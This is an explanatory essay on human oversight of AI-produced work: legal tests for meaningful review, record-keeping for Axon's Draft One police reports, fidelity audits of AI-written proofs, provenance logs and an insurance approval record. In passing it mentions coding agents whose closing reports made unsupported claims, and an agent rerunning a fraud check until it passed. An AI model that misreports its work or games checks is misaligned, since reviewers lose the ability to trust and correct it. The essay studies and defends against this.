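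Stored logs are still useful. An auditor could use them to discover that the agent had opened last year's policy for hundreds of customers, and the insurer could then correct the payments. But six months may be too short a time to keep them, because a customer could discover an underpayment after eight months, when the log may already have been deleted.

The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely, for example from camera images. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing and border control. The rule doesn't require the two reviewers to look at different evidence, so the same blurred image could mislead both.

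### When a person's involvement counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

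Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. If a significant decision is solely automated, the person affected must be able to contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

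An AI recommendation can legally count as the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to accept or refuse a customer.

The claims officer has the authority to change a payment and knows how to calculate one. But she can't consider all the relevant data if the renewal policy is missing from her page and she has no time to look for it. Her approval rate alone doesn't show whether her involvement is meaningful, because someone who receives mostly correct recommendations should approve most of them. The files she opened and how often she changed a wrong payment would be better evidence. Neither law sets a minimum detection rate or lists what a reviewer must see.

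### Draft One's missing drafts

A duty to keep records appears to have changed Draft One, Axon's police-report software, which originally kept no copy of what the AI had written. EFF quotes an Axon product manager who told a panel that keeping no copy was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

Some departments could not list the reports that AI had helped write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that theirs were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a disclosure line in every such report, so an auditor could at least start by finding them. With a keyword search, the office found more than 3,000 from about four months.

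California's Senate Bill 524, which Police1 says the governor signed on 10 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, and it requires four things when AI writes any part of a police report:

- The report must name each AI program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
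- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which video and audio went into the report.

California's law allows the disclosure of AI use to appear either on every page or in the body of the text, although Police1 reports that it must be on every page. Agencies must keep only the first draft, which is enough to compare what the AI wrote with what the officer signed. An early version of the law, described by the California Legislature, would have made them keep every draft.

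A supervisor reading the report before approving it will see the disclosure and the signature, but the law doesn't require anyone to show the supervisor the first draft. EFF describes the draft as something for judges, defence lawyers and auditors to consult.

Draft One now has a setting that stores the AI's original draft before the officer edits it, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May. The setting, which was planned for release in December 2025, is off by default, so a Californian agency has to turn it on or save the drafts some other way. Staff with permission to generate reports can download the stored drafts as plain text.

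The stored draft still may not show where each detail came from. Before the AI writes anything, officers can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Draft One records that they did so but doesn't keep what they typed or said. If officers do this, nobody can tell from the records whether a sentence in the draft came from the recording or from the officer. By another default, people in a newly created user role can read transcripts but can't watch the video, so they can't check the draft against the original recording.

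Axon also offers two settings intended to make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. The other requires the officer to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words, and moving words counts as changing them. An officer could remove the absurd sentences, reorder a paragraph and still submit a report that names the wrong street.

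Realistic errors are harder to spot. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The article gives no detection rate, and the officers had no training in editing AI text. The article suggests that departments plant the kinds of errors AI makes and count how many remain in the submitted reports, or compare reports with the video each month, as police in Boulder, Colorado, have tried.

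### A passing check on the wrong question

A list of passed checks isn't enough if nobody knows what the checks tested. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a way to find this out for AI-produced research. It responds partly to OpenAI's release of 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, far more than referees could read in a reasonable time. About 42 percent of the manuscripts' main results had versions in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof step by step.

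Eigner and colleagues distinguish the *claim* an author states, the *artefact* the software runs (such as a formal theorem or a statistical script), and the *verdict* the software returns (such as "proof accepted"). A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is right about the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim. If an AI changes "odd" to "prime" when translating a theorem into Lean, the formal version may still compile, and Lean may accept a proof of a different theorem.

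An insurer might state that the policy in force has an excess of £350. Software compares the figure with last year's policy and reports a match. The figures do match, but the software checked the wrong document. Running three comparison tools would not help if all three read last year's policy.

Their *fidelity audit* tests whether each artefact matches its claim:

1. Someone writes down the claim word for word, lists every reading of any ambiguous part, and freezes the result so that nobody can swap in an easier claim later.
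2. An auditor, who may be an AI, gets the frozen claim, the source and the finished artefacts. The auditor doesn't see the reasoning of whoever built them, so a persuasive explanation can't stand in for evidence.
3. The auditor works out which artefact checks which claim and compares the result with the builder's own list.
4. The auditor turns each artefact back into a plain sentence, such as "this checks the formula for two values only".
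5. The auditor changes one assumption or number at a time and reruns the check. If a change that should matter makes no difference, the check never used that item.
6. The auditor logs every mismatch and proposes a verdict on each claim, which can be "undecided".

The fifth step would expose the insurer's problem. A tester could change the date of the burst pipe to three years earlier. If the excess still passed the check, the check evidently didn't depend on when the policy was in force.

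Software can't do the whole audit. Eigner and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a formal translation is faithful. They therefore give a person decisions at four points:

| When | What the person decides |
|---|---|
| Before the run | The claims, what would count as success, and any reading that software must not choose |
| After the tools have run | Whether the readings they used were the intended ones |
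| After the audit | Whether to retry, accept a mismatch with a label, change the claim or stop |
| At the end | Whether to accept the verdicts, and who gets credit for what |

One test of part of the framework used the statement that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.36788, so the statement is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system tested both readings. Lean and the Wolfram Language refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB settled neither. Only the person who wrote the statement can say which reading was meant.

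This demonstration isn't evidence that the framework works. Eigner and colleagues didn't run the fidelity audit on the example and haven't measured how many errors the audit finds or how long it takes. The same AI wrote the code for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time.

### Tracing a conclusion back to a page

A second proposal deals with work that combines many sources. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, offer guidelines for literature reviews in which AI helps to find studies, select them and extract their results. Each stage adds to a chain of records:

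- **Removing duplicates:** which records the software merged
- **Selecting studies:** what the AI recommended and where people overruled it
- **Extracting data:** which entries the AI filled in and which a person confirmed in the source
- **Writing up:** whether each statement came from a verified table or from freer drafting

One rule is that a sentence belongs in a research review only if someone can trace it to a verified entry, a documented coding decision or an analysis confirmed against the sources. A reader who doubts that a treatment cut deaths by a tenth could then follow the figure back through the table to a page in the original trial report.

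How much checking an entry needs depends on what an error in it would do. AI can fill in descriptive entries, such as the country of a study, for a person to verify quickly. It can suggest interpretive ones, such as themes, but people have to do the coding. A person must check every number that affects the conclusions, such as a sample size or event count, against the source. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an evaluation in which some models extracted averages and standard deviations with only 24 to 56 percent accuracy, depending on the model and the figure.

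In the insurance case, the excess is a critical number, but checking it against last year's policy would not reveal the error. ARISMA addresses wrong or missing sources at the search stage, where reviewers list a few studies that the search must find. If the search misses one, they fix it before continuing. The insurer could similarly test whether the agent opens the right policy for a few customers who have recently renewed.

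Under the ARISMA guidelines, teams should also log the AI's mistakes and repeat their tests whenever the model, the instructions or the material changes. Moghaddam and Alipour refined the guidelines through interviews with 21 researchers and information specialists, but did not test whether people who have these records catch more errors.

### A common format for provenance

Different programs can only combine such records if they describe events in the same way. PROV, which the web standards body W3C published in 2013, is a general model for this. It has *entities* (things such as documents and figures), *activities* (things that happen to them, such as a search) and *agents* (the people, organisations or software responsible). A PROV record of the claim could include:

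- The policy search *generated* a list of two policies.
- The excess lookup *used* last year's policy.
- The £350 figure *was derived from* last year's policy.
- The excess lookup *was associated with* the insurer's AI agent.

PROV can also record that one document is a revision of another. If the insurer's database marks the renewal as a revision of last year's policy, software can find every payment based on an outdated document. PROV provides the vocabulary but doesn't specify what to record, so an insurer could follow it and still leave out the search results.

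### An approval record for the burst pipe

The officer doesn't need to read PROV statements. She needs a short note drawn from them. Suppose the pipe burst on 12 May, six weeks after the renewal took effect. The note beside the £4,850 recommendation could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Recommend a payment for the burst pipe of 12 May, under the policy in force that day. |
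| Sources and versions | Last year's policy (ended 31 March): read. Renewal (from 1 April): found, not opened. Invoice: read. Photograph 1: read. Photograph 2: would not open. |
| Steps and skipped steps | Searched policies (two results), opened one, calculated the payment twice, kept the second result. Skipped: damage check on photograph 2. |
| Checks run and not run | Subtraction: passed. Excess matches cited policy: passed. Cited policy in force on 12 May: not run. Repair price against local rates: not run. |
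| Uncertain items | Excess: two policies found. Damage: one photograph unseen. |
| Known failure types | Agent often uses an expired policy for recently renewed customers (40 of 150 wrong at last audit). This customer renewed on 1 April. |
| Human edits | None since the agent wrote the page. |

These entries come to about 120 words, which take half a minute to read at 240 words a minute. For an officer with ten claims a day, that is five minutes. The evidence for the items varies a good deal:

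| Item | Error it can expose | Evidence that it helps people | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent did a different job, or the request was wrong | Indirect: people who compared sources such as the request and the output judged agent runs better, but they chose to compare | 4 seconds |
| Sources and versions | An outdated policy or an unread file | Moderate: with source passages, people caught more wrong answers than with an AI's explanation, but this did not test a list of versions | 6 seconds |
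| Steps and skipped steps | A missing step, or data sent to the wrong place | Moderate: a workflow graph helped with these errors, but much less with a wrong choice inside a sensible step | 5 seconds |
| Checks run and not run | A pass that concerns something else | Mixed: a requirement-by-requirement check helped law students, but green ticks may have made other reviewers surer of their mistakes | 6 seconds |
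| Uncertain items | A guess or a gap in the data | Weak: confidence displays mostly changed trust, though a ranked list of doubtful points helped people choose what to check | 2 seconds |
| Known failure types | A recurring fault that the agent doesn't notice | Mixed: descriptions helped most when people learned what to look at again | 6 seconds |
| Human edits | A mistake that a colleague introduced | None from the experiments on reviewers | 2 seconds |

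If the insurer could include only one item, it should be sources and versions. From the entry "Found, not opened", the officer can locate the mistake and see what to do next. The entry on known failures would also lead her to the renewal, but only because an earlier audit had found the same fault.

None of the experiments tested a record like this as a whole. The items might help less together than separately, especially if an officer reads the first three and skips the rest.

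Ordinary software should fill in the sources, steps and checks from the trace. If the agent filled these in itself, the record could contain unsupported claims, as some coding agents' closing reports did. The software also needs a list of expected checks, drawn up in advance, to show which ones never ran, and it should report every run of each check. If the agent ran the fraud check three times to get a pass, the entry should read "two warnings, one pass".

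Some errors would remain. The officer would learn that nobody had compared the £5,200 invoice with local prices, but not that £1,500 is the usual price. She would also have no warning of a renewal that the search missed, unless software compared the policy's end date with the date of the burst pipe.

### Would reviewers have too much to read?

Busy people may ignore all this information or get lost in it. There is some evidence for this concern from one round of the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, in which people became less accurate when they saw everything the AI had produced.

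Warnings can also swamp the reviewer. Suppose each of the seven items wrongly raises a warning on 5 percent of correct claims. If the warnings are independent, the chance that a correct claim has at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and about 30% of the correct claims get false warnings. About 270 of the 900 correct claims would then have a warning. Even if every wrong claim also had one, nearly three-quarters of the claims with warnings would be correct. An officer who keeps checking them and finding nothing wrong will probably start to ignore the warnings.

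A summary solves part of this problem. The officer's page could open with one line, "renewal in force but not opened", and keep the other entries a click away. But someone has to decide what goes into that line, and the officer can easily miss whatever it leaves out. A fixed rule, such as always listing unopened files first, is safer than letting the agent choose what to mention.

Some items don't need a reader. Software can check whether the date of the loss on each claim falls within the policy's dates, and block the payment if it doesn't. The officer would then see only the blocked claims and could focus on questions that no simple rule can settle, such as whether the damage in the photograph matches the invoice.

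For the rest, the insurer can vary the depth of review. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes three levels for AI-produced research: automated checks, human inspection of a random sample plus anything suspicious, and full review for high-stakes claims. Eigner and colleagues would likewise send ambiguous claims and disagreements between tools to a person, and spend less time on claims that different kinds of tools have proved. They warn that if every tool misread a claim in the same way, the claim would appear to have no problems. Neither proposal comes with a test of how many errors it would catch.

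A simple calculation shows when a check is worth its cost. If *q* is the chance that it finds an error, *L* the loss it would prevent and *c* its cost, the check pays for itself when:

*q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose opening the renewal and recalculating takes five minutes and costs the insurer £2.50. Using the wrong excess costs £250, so the check is worthwhile if it finds that error in more than one claim in 100. Among recently renewed customers, 40 of 150 recommendations (27 percent) were wrong, so the check would save an average of about £67 per claim, before its £2.50 cost. For a spoiled-food claim, where a typical error is £10, the check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds 25 percent.

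The result depends on whose losses the insurer counts. A £250 underpayment saves the insurer £250 at the customer's expense. If the insurer counts only its own losses, its officers will spend their time on overpayments and approve underpayments with little checking.

Review by risk also depends on putting cases in the right category. By default, Draft One will not write reports about felonies or arrests, but it relies on the officer to enter the type of incident. According to Axon's guide, the audit trail shows when someone is blocked, changes the incident type and tries again. An insurer could watch for similar changes, and it would need to fully check a random sample of its "low-risk" claims to find out whether they were classified correctly.
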